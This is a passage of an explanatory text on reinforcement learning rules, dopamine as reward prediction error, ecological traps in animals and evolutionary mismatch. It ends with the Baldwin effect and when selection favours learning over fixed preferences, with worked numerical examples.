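The agent has just left state s and entered state s′. V(s) is its estimate of the total discounted reward to come from s, r is the reward it received on this step, and γ is the discount factor. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted reward the agent now expects, minus the reward it expected a moment ago.

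A prediction can be a better training signal than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. The player then reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. A learner that goes by outcomes records the unfamiliar position as a winning one, but a temporal-difference learner records it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

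This inference assumes that the chances from the bad position don't depend on how the player got there. Sutton proved that, under an assumption of this kind, the predictions settle, on average, on the correct values for a simple class of problems. He also showed that if a learner goes over the same limited data repeatedly, the rule arrives at the predictions that would be right if the best-fitting model of the data were exactly true. The conventional method instead produces the predictions that best match past outcomes, including those due to luck.

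### Four states and one reward

Suppose an agent always passes through states A, B, C and D in that order, and receives a reward of 10 when it leaves D and no reward at any other step. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0. The agent updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state.

On the first pass, the estimates for A, B and C stay at 0, because each step from them brings no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0. When the agent leaves D, the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and V(D) rises by half of that, to 5. On the second pass, the step from C leads to D, whose estimate is now 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and V(C) rises to 2.25.

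| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 6.26 | 8.44 | 9.92 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Eventually | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Value moves back by one state per pass. A's value eventually reaches 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, which gives the agent a signal at A that stands in for a reward it will get only on leaving D. The agent never has to picture the route, because each state's estimate depends only on the next one.

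### From states to actions

State values guide a choice only if the agent knows which action leads to which state, as the textbook chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* points out. Christopher Watkins removed this requirement in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, by giving a value to each action in each state. His rule, Q-learning, is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

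Here a is the action the agent took, and Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted reward if it takes a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in the new state. The rule uses this value even if the agent takes a different action next, so the agent can experiment without lowering its estimates for the states where it experiments. Watkins's page about the thesis, *PhD Thesis*, describes the method as incremental dynamic programming, a step-by-step version of solving a decision problem backwards from its end. The thesis sketched a proof that the estimates converge, and Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof in 1992. The full proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

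To see why that requirement matters, suppose A in the chain also has a side exit that gives a reward of 3 immediately and ends the pass. Continuing to B is worth 7.29, but the estimate for continuing exceeds 3 only after seven trips along the whole chain. An agent that tries the exit first, and then always picks the action with the highest estimate, will never make those trips, so it behaves like a myopic agent even though its discount factor is 0.9.

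In 1989, Barto, Sutton and Watkins observed in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that tasks with delayed consequences are very common but hard for supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for each case. Q-learning needs no teacher, only a reward that arrives at some point.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected the temporal-difference rule with recordings from the brains of monkeys. Schultz had measured the firing of single midbrain cells that release dopamine. When a drop of fruit juice arrived unexpectedly, the cells fired a burst. After a light or sound had regularly come before the juice, they fired at that signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the signal came but the juice did not, their firing dropped below its normal rate about when the juice was due.

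The prediction errors in the chain follow the same pattern. On the first pass, the only error is +10, at the reward. After long training, that error is 0. If the agent can't tell when a pass will begin, arriving at A produces an error of 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. If the reward then doesn't come, the error on leaving D is 0 − 10 = −10. Schultz, Dayan and Montague applied the rule to the monkeys by treating each moment after the signal as a separate state, which assumes that the brain tracks the time since the signal.

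The dopamine burst is therefore closer to a correction than to a reward, and it probably isn't the feeling of pleasure. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* attributes that feeling mainly to the brain's opioids and links dopamine to learning and choosing actions. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, cites evidence that dopamine also helps animals learn which event follows which, which is more than a simple reward prediction error would do.

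In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account of dopamine. They proposed that dopamine helps animals look back from an important event and learn what tends to come before it. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. Their dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, which the prediction-error account gives no reason to expect.

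Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which mice learned that an odour predicted water, then received extra water between trials. The dopamine response to that odour fell when the extra water came without warning, but not when a second odour preceded it. The original odour preceded the same share of all rewards in both cases, so a theory in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it predicts no difference. A temporal-difference model predicts the difference if it treats the interval between trials as a state with its own value. The result is good evidence against the rival theory, but it does not explain the growing response to random sugar water. Prediction error remains the best-supported explanation of these brief dopamine bursts, though it is probably incomplete.

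### What learned signals depend on

With no reward at the end of the chain, every error is 0 and every estimate stays at 0. Learning can pass value along, but the value has to come from a primary reward. Sutton uses Samuel's program to show what happens when the estimates are only weakly tied to a reward. The program never corrected its score for the last position against the actual result of the game, so a formula that gave every position the same score would have produced no errors, despite being useless for play. The fixed weight on pieces made such a formula less likely but could not rule it out, because the learned terms could cancel that weight. Samuel found that the program sometimes got worse during long sessions against itself, and that setting its largest weight to zero started it improving again. He thought it had been stuck on a local peak. Sutton suggests that it may have drifted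 towards scores that hardly changed and had little to do with winning.

Learning also takes repetition. After five passes, V(A) has reached only 19% of its final value. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but at a rate of 1 each new result would completely replace the previous estimate. If the chain ended in injury, the agent would be injured on every pass.

When the pairing stops, a learned signal fades. If the reward disappears after long training, V(D) falls from 10 to 5 on the first pass, but V(A) doesn't change for three passes, because the loss has to travel back through the chain as the gain did. Rigoli describes a similar result in animals, from a study by Robert Rescorla in which a light came before food, and later a tone came before the light. When the experimenter made the food unattractive, the animals stopped responding to the light but went on responding to the tone.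 The temporal-difference rule can explain why value persists at the tone, which is further from the food, but not why the response to the light stopped so quickly. That requires a memory that this light meant this particular food. A response that has disappeared in one cage can also come back in a different one, or after some time has passed.

Long delays make these problems worse. In a chain of 100 states with the same learning rate, the estimate for the first state stays at 0 for 99 passes and reaches half its final value on pass 199. With a discount factor of 0.9, the final value is only about 0.0003. A discount factor of 0.99 raises it to 3.7 but doesn't reduce the number of passes needed.

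Sutton's wider family of rules is faster because each error also corrects the states visited earlier. The weight of the correction is multiplied by γλ for every step back, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, V(A) reaches 3.65 after a single pass, but the estimates then follow actual outcomes, so the learner again mistakes a lucky win for a good position. All of these rules also work poorly when the events between an act and its effect differ every time, as they usually do in the hours between a meal and an illness. Rats can still learn to avoid a taste across such a gap, but they rely on an inherited readiness to link taste with illness.

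### An event that kills the learner

An animal cannot learn from its own death at any learning rate, because the rule changes an estimate after the agent has entered the next state, and a dead animal doesn't enter one. Samuel's program could learn from lost positions because it went on to play more games. Programmers describe simulated agents as dying, but they usually keep the learned values for the next attempt.

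Animals that survive visits to a deadly place learn to overvalue it. Suppose that each visit to a river bank brings a benefit of 1, but a crocodile kills one visitor in 20, a loss of 100. The expected value of a visit is 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4. But every living animal has experienced only the benefit, so its estimate of that value approaches 1. After 20 visits, about 64% of the animals are dead, and the remaining 36% have each had 20 good experiences.

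An animal can't learn from an event that kills it, but it can learn about the danger in other ways. A bite that isn't fatal can teach it to stay away, if pain is already a primary punisher. It can also learn by watching another animal being killed or showing alarm, as the laboratory monkeys did when they watched their parents react to a snake. An animal that can reason may work out the danger. Without any such warning, deaths can lead to avoidance only through natural selection, as the illnesses caused by the bitter fruit did.

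### Following the agent's own surroundings

A learned signal has the advantage of fitting the agent's own environment. In the simulated worlds of Singh and colleagues, the corners with food and water varied, so an inherited liking for one particular corner would usually have been useless, but a learned value attaches to whichever corner holds the water. The signal also adjusts when rewards change. If the reward at the end of the chain drops from 10 to 2, V(D) falls to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 over the next four passes.

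Learned value can attach to objects that no ancestor encountered. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for fetching orange juice and comes to value standing next to the fridge. The chapter also describes a drawback, using the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for every speck of dust it collects. After some time in an unusually dusty building, the robot comes to expect that much dust everywhere. When it returns to a normal room, its prediction errors are negative, even though it collects as much dust there as it did before.

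### How much of human reward is acquired?

These examples leave open whether a learned proxy is ever more than a means. A rat might press a lever for a light only because it expects the light to bring food. Rigoli's review of conditioned reinforcement, the process that produces secondary rewards, centers on this question and relies most on an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They were working for the cue itself, so learning can add new ends to the ones an animal inherits.

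Rigoli suggests that this saves effort. Working out every step from a present choice to an eventual meal is often too much for a brain, and seeking things that usually lead to meals is much easier. The drawback is that an animal may work for a sign of something it no longer wants, as the rats did in the experiment.

Rigoli counts food, water, sexual partners and pain as innate incentives in humans, and includes social contact because very young children in every culture studied seek bonding and cooperation. Even an innate incentive depends partly on learning. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat until they were full. In a test where pressing brought no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after a few presses had brought them food while they were full. This qualifies the test for goal-directed action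 described earlier, because an animal may have to try a food when it isn't hungry before it treats the food as worth less.

Money and praise are the usual examples of acquired human rewards. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought such rewards were especially powerful because they come before many different primary ones. Rigoli finds only modest experimental support for this. People may also acquire an end by watching others pursue it. In a study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five worked no better for plastic discs until they had seen other children receive them. Rigoli considers such studies the best evidence for learning ends by imitation. But the children might have guessed that something adults hand out is useful or brings approval, which would make the discs a means rather than an end.

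Curiosity is harder to classify as innate or learned. Rigoli lists it as innate but then suggests that it may be acquired, because a child values a new toy for being new and values it less as it becomes familiar. That argument seems to confuse the tendency to find new things rewarding with its results. Experience determines which toys are new to a child, but the tendency itself can still be inherited, as Singh and colleagues conclude from how early exploration begins.

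The review gives no figure for the share of human reward that is innate, and it is unclear what that would measure. A cue that becomes rewarding through pairing gets its value from an innate incentive, directly or through other cues, so most acquired rewards would count as both innate and acquired. The experiments show that rats can learn to want things for their own sake. The evidence that people want money or status for its own sake is much less direct, because nobody has run the equivalent of Parkinson's test by removing the value of everything that money can buy.

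## From 1972: what happens when the environment changes

A learned signal fades when the reward behind it stops coming, but an inherited signal keeps its full force in every individual even if the later effect changes, because the animal never checks the signal against that effect. Only selection over generations can alter it.

Female mayflies must lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light it reflects (light whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side). While little else near a stream reflected such light, females that flew towards it left more offspring, so selection gave the light a positive value. Then people built asphalt roads beside the streams. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports that dark, smooth asphalt reflects the same kind of light and that mayflies lay their eggs on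 it. These eggs all die, but the light attracts the next generation just as strongly. This is a mismatch, because the light no longer reliably leads to water.

An inherited value can fail in three ways. The cue can be wrong because it now appears without its old effect, as it does for the mayflies over asphalt. The strength can be wrong when the cue still predicts the effect but the signal is too strong or too weak for current conditions. In the earlier fruit example, the risk fell and left an aversion of 5 where 0.5 would have matched the harm. Finally, the signal can be missing, and the animal does not react to a danger its ancestors never met or had not met for a long time.

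### Ecological traps

The term "ecological trap" comes from a study of ducks that nested among gulls. Dwernychuk and Boag (1972), in *Ducks Nesting in Association with Gulls*, followed the birds for three years on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away, and the researchers estimated that more than 90% of the duck eggs would have hatched if they had not disturbed the ducks by trapping them. But many ducklings died in their first week, and more died where there were more gulls. None survived when nesting gulls approached 500 pairs. The ducks' habit of nesting among other birds may have formed around terns, which also drive off egg-eating birds but are less dangerous to ducklings.

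In an ecological trap, an animal chooses a poor habitat because of cues that used to go with good habitat. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) proposed the wider term "evolutionary trap" for any decision that goes wrong in this way, including what to eat and whom to mate with.

*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) sets the criteria for proving a trap. A researcher has to show that animals prefer one habitat to another, or like the two equally, even though their fitness is lower in the preferred or equally liked one. Many studies counted animals and took crowding as a sign of preference, but a habitat can also fill up with animals that stronger rivals have pushed out of a better one. Of 45 papers that claimed a trap or that others cited as showing one, only eight had a reasonable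 measure of preference, and only five met all the criteria. Even the duck study did not meet them all, because it did not measure whether the ducks preferred to nest near gulls.

Robertson and Hutto call a trap severe if animals prefer the worse habitat, and equal-preference if they can't tell the two habitats apart. Suppose, for illustration, that a female leaves an average of 1.5 surviving daughters in the good habitat and 0.5 in the bad one. If half the females settle in each, the overall average is 1 and the population holds steady. If 80% settle in the bad habitat, the average is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the population shrinks by 30% each generation.

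A trap can form when a poor habitat becomes more attractive, an attractive habitat becomes worse, or both. Robertson and Hutto illustrate the combined case with an experiment by Aimee Weldon and Nick Haddad on indigo buntings, small songbirds that like forest edges. Weldon and Haddad cut some patches with extra edge, and these attracted older males, which were more likely to return from year to year. But birds in those patches raised fewer young, presumably because edges also attract nest predators.

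### Mayflies, beetles and turtles

To find out what attracts mayflies to roads, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on an asphalt road beside a stream near Budapest, changing their positions at random. They counted how many mayflies landed on a patch ten centimetres square in 30 seconds. In fourteen counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The highest single count on the black plastic was 166.

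Further tests ruled out simpler explanations. The sheets did not differ in temperature, so the mayflies were not choosing the warmest one. Darkness alone did not attract them either, since in five counts of another species, 241 landed on the shiny black plastic and only one on matt black cloth, which does not polarise light in the same way. In a later field experiment, reported in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, mayflies practically ignored a black surface with the fine texture of a rose petal, which polarises light only weakly.

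The landing counts compare artificial surfaces with one another, not with the stream, so the claim that a road can be more attractive than water is based on measurements of the light each reflects. The harm from laying eggs on a road is much clearer, because one egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs and none survive on asphalt. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* cites a count of 1.5 million mayflies on a lamp-lit road surface in one night.

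A better-known case has weaker evidence. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) described male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles in Western Australia. The males fly in search of the large, flightless females (Australian Geographic, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). Gwynne and Rentz placed four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles, and six males mounted bottles in all, according to the passage quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). The beetles stayed until the researchers removed them, and one male stayed on a bottle while ants bit him.

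Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to its small bumps, which reflect light much as a female's pitted wing cases do. The bottles attracted males in the test, but the test included no female for comparison. It therefore can't show that males preferred the bottles to females, as they would if the bottles were a supernormal stimulus.

Sea turtles hatch on beaches at night and head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark coast is over the sea. Lamps on buildings and roads can lead them inland, where, as Robertson and Hutto note, they are unlikely to survive. Michael Salmon and Blair Witherington reported in 1995 that artificial lights misled loggerhead hatchlings less under a full moon, when lamps stand out less. This is an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because the hatchlings are choosing a direction and not a place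 to live.

### Why experience often doesn't correct the error

A hatchling crawls to the sea only once, so it can't do better on a second attempt. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives this as one of several reasons why animals that can learn still stay in traps. Some errors are fatal, and others have results the animal never sees. For example, a frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves does not find out if the pond dries up before the tadpoles mature.

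Learning can even create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which adults can get easily but which are poor food for chicks. To stop, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time. The opposite error, avoiding something harmless or useful, also lasts, because an animal that stays away gets no evidence that it is wrong, as happened with the agent that refused every bitter fruit.

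If individuals don't learn, the population has to evolve or decline. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman warn that it can die out if its numbers fall too low before it adapts. Fletcher and colleagues (2012) modelled both processes together and found that extinction is more likely when existing habitat gets worse than when people add a new, deceptive habitat. One likely reason is that a new trap leaves the old habitat intact. They also found considerable potential for rapid evolution to save a population. Field evidence on this is limited because, according to the review *Ecological traps*, most studies compare a few neighbouring patches of habitat and do not follow whole populations.

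### Animals without fear

In the Galápagos in 1835, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. He thought animals on remote islands were tame because they had evolved without dangerous predators. William Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2014 by comparing how close a person could get to lizards of 66 species before they ran. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and the distance was shorter on islands farther from the mainland.

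Fear takes time and energy, so where there are no predators, selection no longer maintains it and may remove it. The loss becomes dangerous when predators arrive. Marine iguanas in the Galápagos lived almost without predators for millions of years, until people brought cats and dogs about 150 years ago. In 2007, Thomas Rödl and colleagues reported that iguanas without experience of predators showed no rise in stress hormone when a person chased them. After some experience, the hormone response returned and the iguanas began to flee earlier. But to escape a dog or cat, they would still have had to flee when it was roughly ten times farther away.

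The northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial, seems to have lost its fear much faster. In 2003, toxic cane toads were spreading across the mainland, so conservationists moved some quolls to an island that had no dingoes or cats. Thirteen generations later, Christopher Jolly, Jonathan Webb and Ben Phillips exposed island and mainland quolls to the scents of both predators. The mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided the scents, but the island quolls and their captive-born offspring did not.

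The captive-born animals are the most informative part of the 2018 study. None of them had met a predator, so the difference between them was probably inherited. The cause of the loss is less certain. Avoiding predators may have been a disadvantage on the island, but chance can also change which traits a small founding group passes on. The study covered only one island population.

### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

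Most quolls have no inherited signal that cane toads are dangerous. Australia has no native toads, and people introduced cane toads to Queensland in 1935. A quoll treats a toad as it would a large frog, and the poison often kills it during its first attack. The quoll has a wrong cue, because the toad looks like food, and a missing signal, because nothing about the toad repels it. Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) point out in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* that native animals can adjust to an invader by learning or by evolving. A quoll that dies during its first encounter cannot learn from it, but its surviving relatives may still evolve.

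Animals readily link a taste with later illness, so Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine used nausea to teach young captive quolls to avoid toads. They fed each quoll a dead toad that was too small to kill it and laced with a drug that causes nausea. They then released trained and untrained quolls in an area with toads and tracked them by radio. In 2010 they reported that the trained quolls survived up to five times as long as the untrained ones.

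Here a learned signal replaces a missing inherited one. Quolls inherit an aversion to nausea, and training links nausea to toads before a toad can kill them. Because this link is learned, each new generation needs training unless young quolls learn from their mothers or from eating small toads. Teigan Cremona and colleagues used genetic tests to trace the descendants of trained females released in Kakadu National Park, and reported in 2017 that some had survived and bred among toads. To train wild quolls without catching them, Naomi Indigo and colleagues made sausages from toad meat and the same drug. They reported in 2018 that quolls that had eaten the sausages showed less interest in toads.

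Training quolls to avoid toads does not protect them from other dangers. The reintroduced population in Kakadu stayed small because so many quolls died, many of them killed by dingoes. When biologists trained quolls from the predator-free island and released them in another part of the park in 2016, dingoes were again a major cause of death. These quolls had lost their fear of dingoes while living on the island, where they were safe from toads.

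Some quolls already have an inherited tendency to avoid toads. In 2017 Ella Kelly and Ben Phillips studied quolls from parts of Queensland where the species had survived the toads' arrival. These quolls tended to leave toads alone, and so did their captive-born offspring, which had never encountered a toad. The most likely explanation is that the toads killed most of the quolls that attacked them, leaving a population in which avoidance was common.

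### Dawkins's list

Richard Dawkins applied the same reasoning to people in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He imagined genes giving an animal two lists, one of rewarding things, such as a sweet taste, orgasm, mild temperature and a smiling child, and one of unpleasant things, such as pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child. The animal then repeats whatever leads to anything on the first list and avoids whatever leads to anything on the second. Rolls's account of genes for goals has the same structure.

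Dawkins also saw the weakness of such a list, which amounts to a prediction that sweet things will go on being good for the animal. The prediction fails with saccharin, and where sugar is so plentiful that the animal can eat a dangerous amount. Saccharin is a wrong cue because its sweetness comes without the energy. Sugar still supplies energy, but a liking that was useful when sweet food was scarce is too strong when it is always available.

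### Can anyone check a claim about the past?

Mismatch explanations of human behaviour depend on how our ancestors lived, but they left few traces of this. In 1987 the biologist Austin Hughes called explaining present behaviour by past advantages "very weak methodologically". He argued that common behaviours affect people's fitness now, so a biological explanation should appeal to those present effects.

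Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reply that Hughes has the causes in the wrong order. An individual's genes are fixed at conception, before its behaviour has any consequences, and selection cannot respond to conditions that have not yet occurred. If people behave in ways that raise their fitness today, they do so because they inherited suitable mechanisms from the past and because present conditions still resemble past ones in the ways that matter. A good fit between behaviour and present conditions therefore needs a historical explanation as much as a bad fit does.

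Tooby and Cosmides are right about the direction of cause, but their reply doesn't show what any particular past environment was like. The philosopher Subrena Smith argued in 2020 that evolutionary psychologists would have to match a mechanism in present minds with one in ancestral minds that did the same job, and that they have no adequate way to do so. The relevant past may also be recent, since Tooby and Cosmides themselves say it begins one generation ago. Many adults can digest milk because of genetic changes that spread within the last 10,000 years, after people began to keep dairy animals. So it isn't safe to assume that human bodies and preferences still fit only the Stone Age.

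A convincing mismatch explanation needs evidence that a signal is inherited, that it was once associated with a benefit, and that this association is now less reliable. The evidence for diet, drugs and phobias meets these requirements to different degrees.

### Diet

The explanation works best for diet. Infants like sweetness very early, which suggests that the preference is inherited. Researchers often look for evidence about the past among people who still live by hunting and gathering. When Colette Berbesque and Frank Marlowe asked Hadza foragers in Tanzania to rank their foods, both men and women put honey first. The Hadza are modern people, so they are an imperfect guide to how our ancestors lived, but their ranking shows that a strong liking for sweetness can lead people to a rich source of energy where they can't buy sugar.

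The best evidence that modern food leads people to overeat comes from an experiment that Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a clinic for four weeks and ate as much as they liked. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, and two weeks on minimally processed food. They ate about 500 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kilograms, and they lost about the same amount on the minimally processed diet. But the researchers matched the sugar, fat and fibre in the meals offered, so Dawkins's example cannot explain the whole difference. People ate the processed food faster, and its solid parts contained more energy per gram.

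An inherited taste also can't explain by itself why obesity rose sharply when it did, in the late twentieth century. Sugar was cheap in many countries long before then, so changes in the food supply must explain the timing. And harming health doesn't always reduce evolutionary fitness. Heart disease usually kills people after they have had children, so a diet can shorten lives with only a small effect on the number of descendants.

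### Drugs

Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued in 1997 that purified drugs and fast ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in human history. A drug such as cocaine acts directly on the brain systems that respond to rewards, so it can produce a signal of benefit when there is none. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to a lever that injected cocaine into their veins. Within 30 days, 90% of the rats had died.

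Those rats lived alone with little else to do, so the result is a poor guide to how strong the drug's signal is compared with others. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues made rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Cocaine can drive behaviour to a fatal extreme, but it does not always overpower an ordinary inherited reward.

Other researchers dispute that drugs are new. Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 2008 that nicotine and several other drugs are poisons that plants evolved as a defence against animals. Our ancestors ate plants containing such poisons for millions of years, and we have enzymes that break them down. On this view, the puzzle is why selection did not make people dislike these drugs. Our ancestors' exposure to alcohol also goes back further than William James supposed when he wrote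 that few of them had the chance to get drunk. Matthew Carrigan and colleagues reconstructed ancient versions of a digestive enzyme and reported in 2015 that a change about ten million years ago made it some 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. Ancestors who ate fermenting fruit probably consumed alcohol often, though in small amounts. The mismatch explanation still holds for purified cocaine and strong spirits, where the dose is new, but is much weaker for drugs as a whole.

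### Phobias

People in cities often fear snakes and spiders, which rarely hurt them, and seldom fear electrical sockets or cars. The usual mismatch explanation is that the old fears are too strong for present conditions and fears of modern dangers are missing. An inherited readiness to fear snakes is plausible, because monkeys in the experiments learned to fear snakes but not flowers. The case for spiders is weaker, because few species are dangerous to people.

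Much of the evidence in humans came from laboratory studies that paired pictures with mild electric shocks. If people are predisposed to fear snakes, their fear of snake pictures should outlast their fear of flower pictures once the shocks stop. Some early studies found this, but Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 such studies in 2018 and found only limited support.

Another line of evidence is that people find snakes and spiders among other pictures faster than harmless things. In 2007 Elaine Fox and colleagues repeated the test with guns, and people found them as quickly as snakes. Nobody inherited a readiness to notice guns, so learning that something is dangerous can make people find it just as fast.

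## From 1987: when selection favours a fixed signal and when learning

Learning can make people pick out a gun as fast as a snake, but selection still fixes some signals, partly because experience can come too late, as it does for a quoll that bites a toad. Learning also has drawbacks, and it brings no benefit if an animal already responds correctly from birth. However, what animals learn can change what their descendants inherit.

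### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 James Mark Baldwin explained how a learned habit could become an instinct even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that can learn a useful habit survive where others die. Some of them happen to be born with part of the habit. They have less to learn and make fewer mistakes, so they leave more young, and over many generations the habit becomes inborn. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) quotes Baldwin as saying that the species evolves "in the directions thus ratified by intelligence". This process, now known as the Baldwin effect, needs only ordinary selection, unlike Spencer's inheritance of acquired changes.

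Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated how learning can guide evolution in 1987, using a problem that evolution could hardly solve without learning. Each creature had 20 switches in its brain. Only one setting of all 20 was useful, and a creature with 19 switches right did no better than one with none. Selection usually works by keeping small improvements, but here there were none. Without learning, a population would have to find the one useful combination by chance out of 2²⁰, or about a million.

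In the simulation, a gene could set its switch correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open. At the start about half the genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. During its life a creature tried random settings of its open switches, up to 1,000 times, and stopped if it found the useful combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more likely it was to become a parent, up to 20 times as likely as a creature that never succeeded. Offspring inherited the genes, with open ones still open, but not the settings their parents had found.

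A creature with even one wrong gene could never succeed, and the chance of having no wrong genes was 0.75²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000. A creature with ten right genes and ten open ones had 1,024 settings to search and a 62% chance of finding the useful one in time. If a creature that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, this creature's expected fitness is about 7.9, and that of a creature with eleven right genes and nine open ones is about 11.6. Learning therefore allowed selection to favour creatures that were closer to the full set of right genes, rather than only those that had the full set.

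Wrong genes soon disappeared from the population, but many open ones remained. A creature with one open switch needs only about two tries to set it, so its fitness is 19.96, compared with 20 for a creature born with every switch set correctly. That difference is too small for selection to act on quickly. Learning initially helped the population evolve towards the correct settings, but then removed most of the selection pressure to make them all inborn.

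Batali and Grundy point out that the model leaves out a crucial part of the problem, because the experimenters decided when a creature had found the solution and should stop searching. A real animal has to judge for itself whether what it just did was beneficial. Baldwin's answer was that animals repeat what gives pleasure, but he treated "pleasure-giving" and "beneficial" as the same thing. Selection first has to produce an animal that feels pleasure in beneficial conditions.

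Batali and Grundy add that learning can't supply all of this evaluation, since every learned value ultimately depends on a primary reward. Selection must therefore fix at least one signal that indicates whether an animal's behaviour is working.

### Two kinds of predictability

Whether a changing environment favours learning depends partly on the kind of change, so the common view that stable environments favour instinct and changing ones favour learning is too simple. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, observe that theorists agree that the speed and predictability of environmental change are important, but define change differently in their models. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime, which have opposite effects on the value of learning.

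A simplified version of his argument uses two foods, A and B, one of which is better in any given generation. A is better in a fraction *f* of generations, where *f* is at least 0.5. An animal's early experience points to the better food with probability *r*, the reliability of experience. Choosing the better food is worth *b*, choosing the worse one is worth nothing, and being able to learn costs *c*. An animal with a fixed preference for A gains *fb* on average. An animal that follows its experience gains *rb* − *c*. Learning therefore pays when

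(*r* − *f*) *b* > *c*

The table gives some examples with *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.05.

| How often A is better (*f*) | Reliability of experience (*r*) | Fixed preference | Learning | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Fixed |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Fixed |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Learning |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Learning |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Fixed |

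In the last row, the better food is completely unpredictable from one generation to the next, but selection doesn't favour learning because experience is no better than a guess. In the third row, A is better nine times out of ten, and selection favours learning because experience is right even more often than that.

The reliability of experience depends partly on how much conditions change within a lifetime. Suppose an animal's first taste of two foods identifies the better one 90% of the time, and that food has a 90% chance of still being better when the animal chooses later. Experience then identifies the better food with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, where the second term covers cases in which a wrong first impression becomes right because the foods have switched rank.

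A delayed consequence also reduces reliability. If a food's harm appears only after the animal has made all its choices, the animal's experience contains no information about the harm, so *r* is 0.5. Selection then favours a fixed preference whenever A is better even slightly more often than B. The same is true if the first attempt kills the animal.

Averages can also understate the value of learning, because numbers multiply from one generation to the next. Suppose the right choice leaves two surviving offspring and the wrong one leaves one, and option A is right in three generations out of four. A population with a fixed preference for A grows eightfold in four generations, or by a factor of 1.68 per generation. Learners who are each right 70% of the time grow by a factor of 1.7 in every generation, before any cost of learning. They grow slightly faster, although they are right less often,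 because they never all choose wrongly in the same generation. This advantage disappears if misleading experience affects the whole population at once.

### Selecting flies for learning

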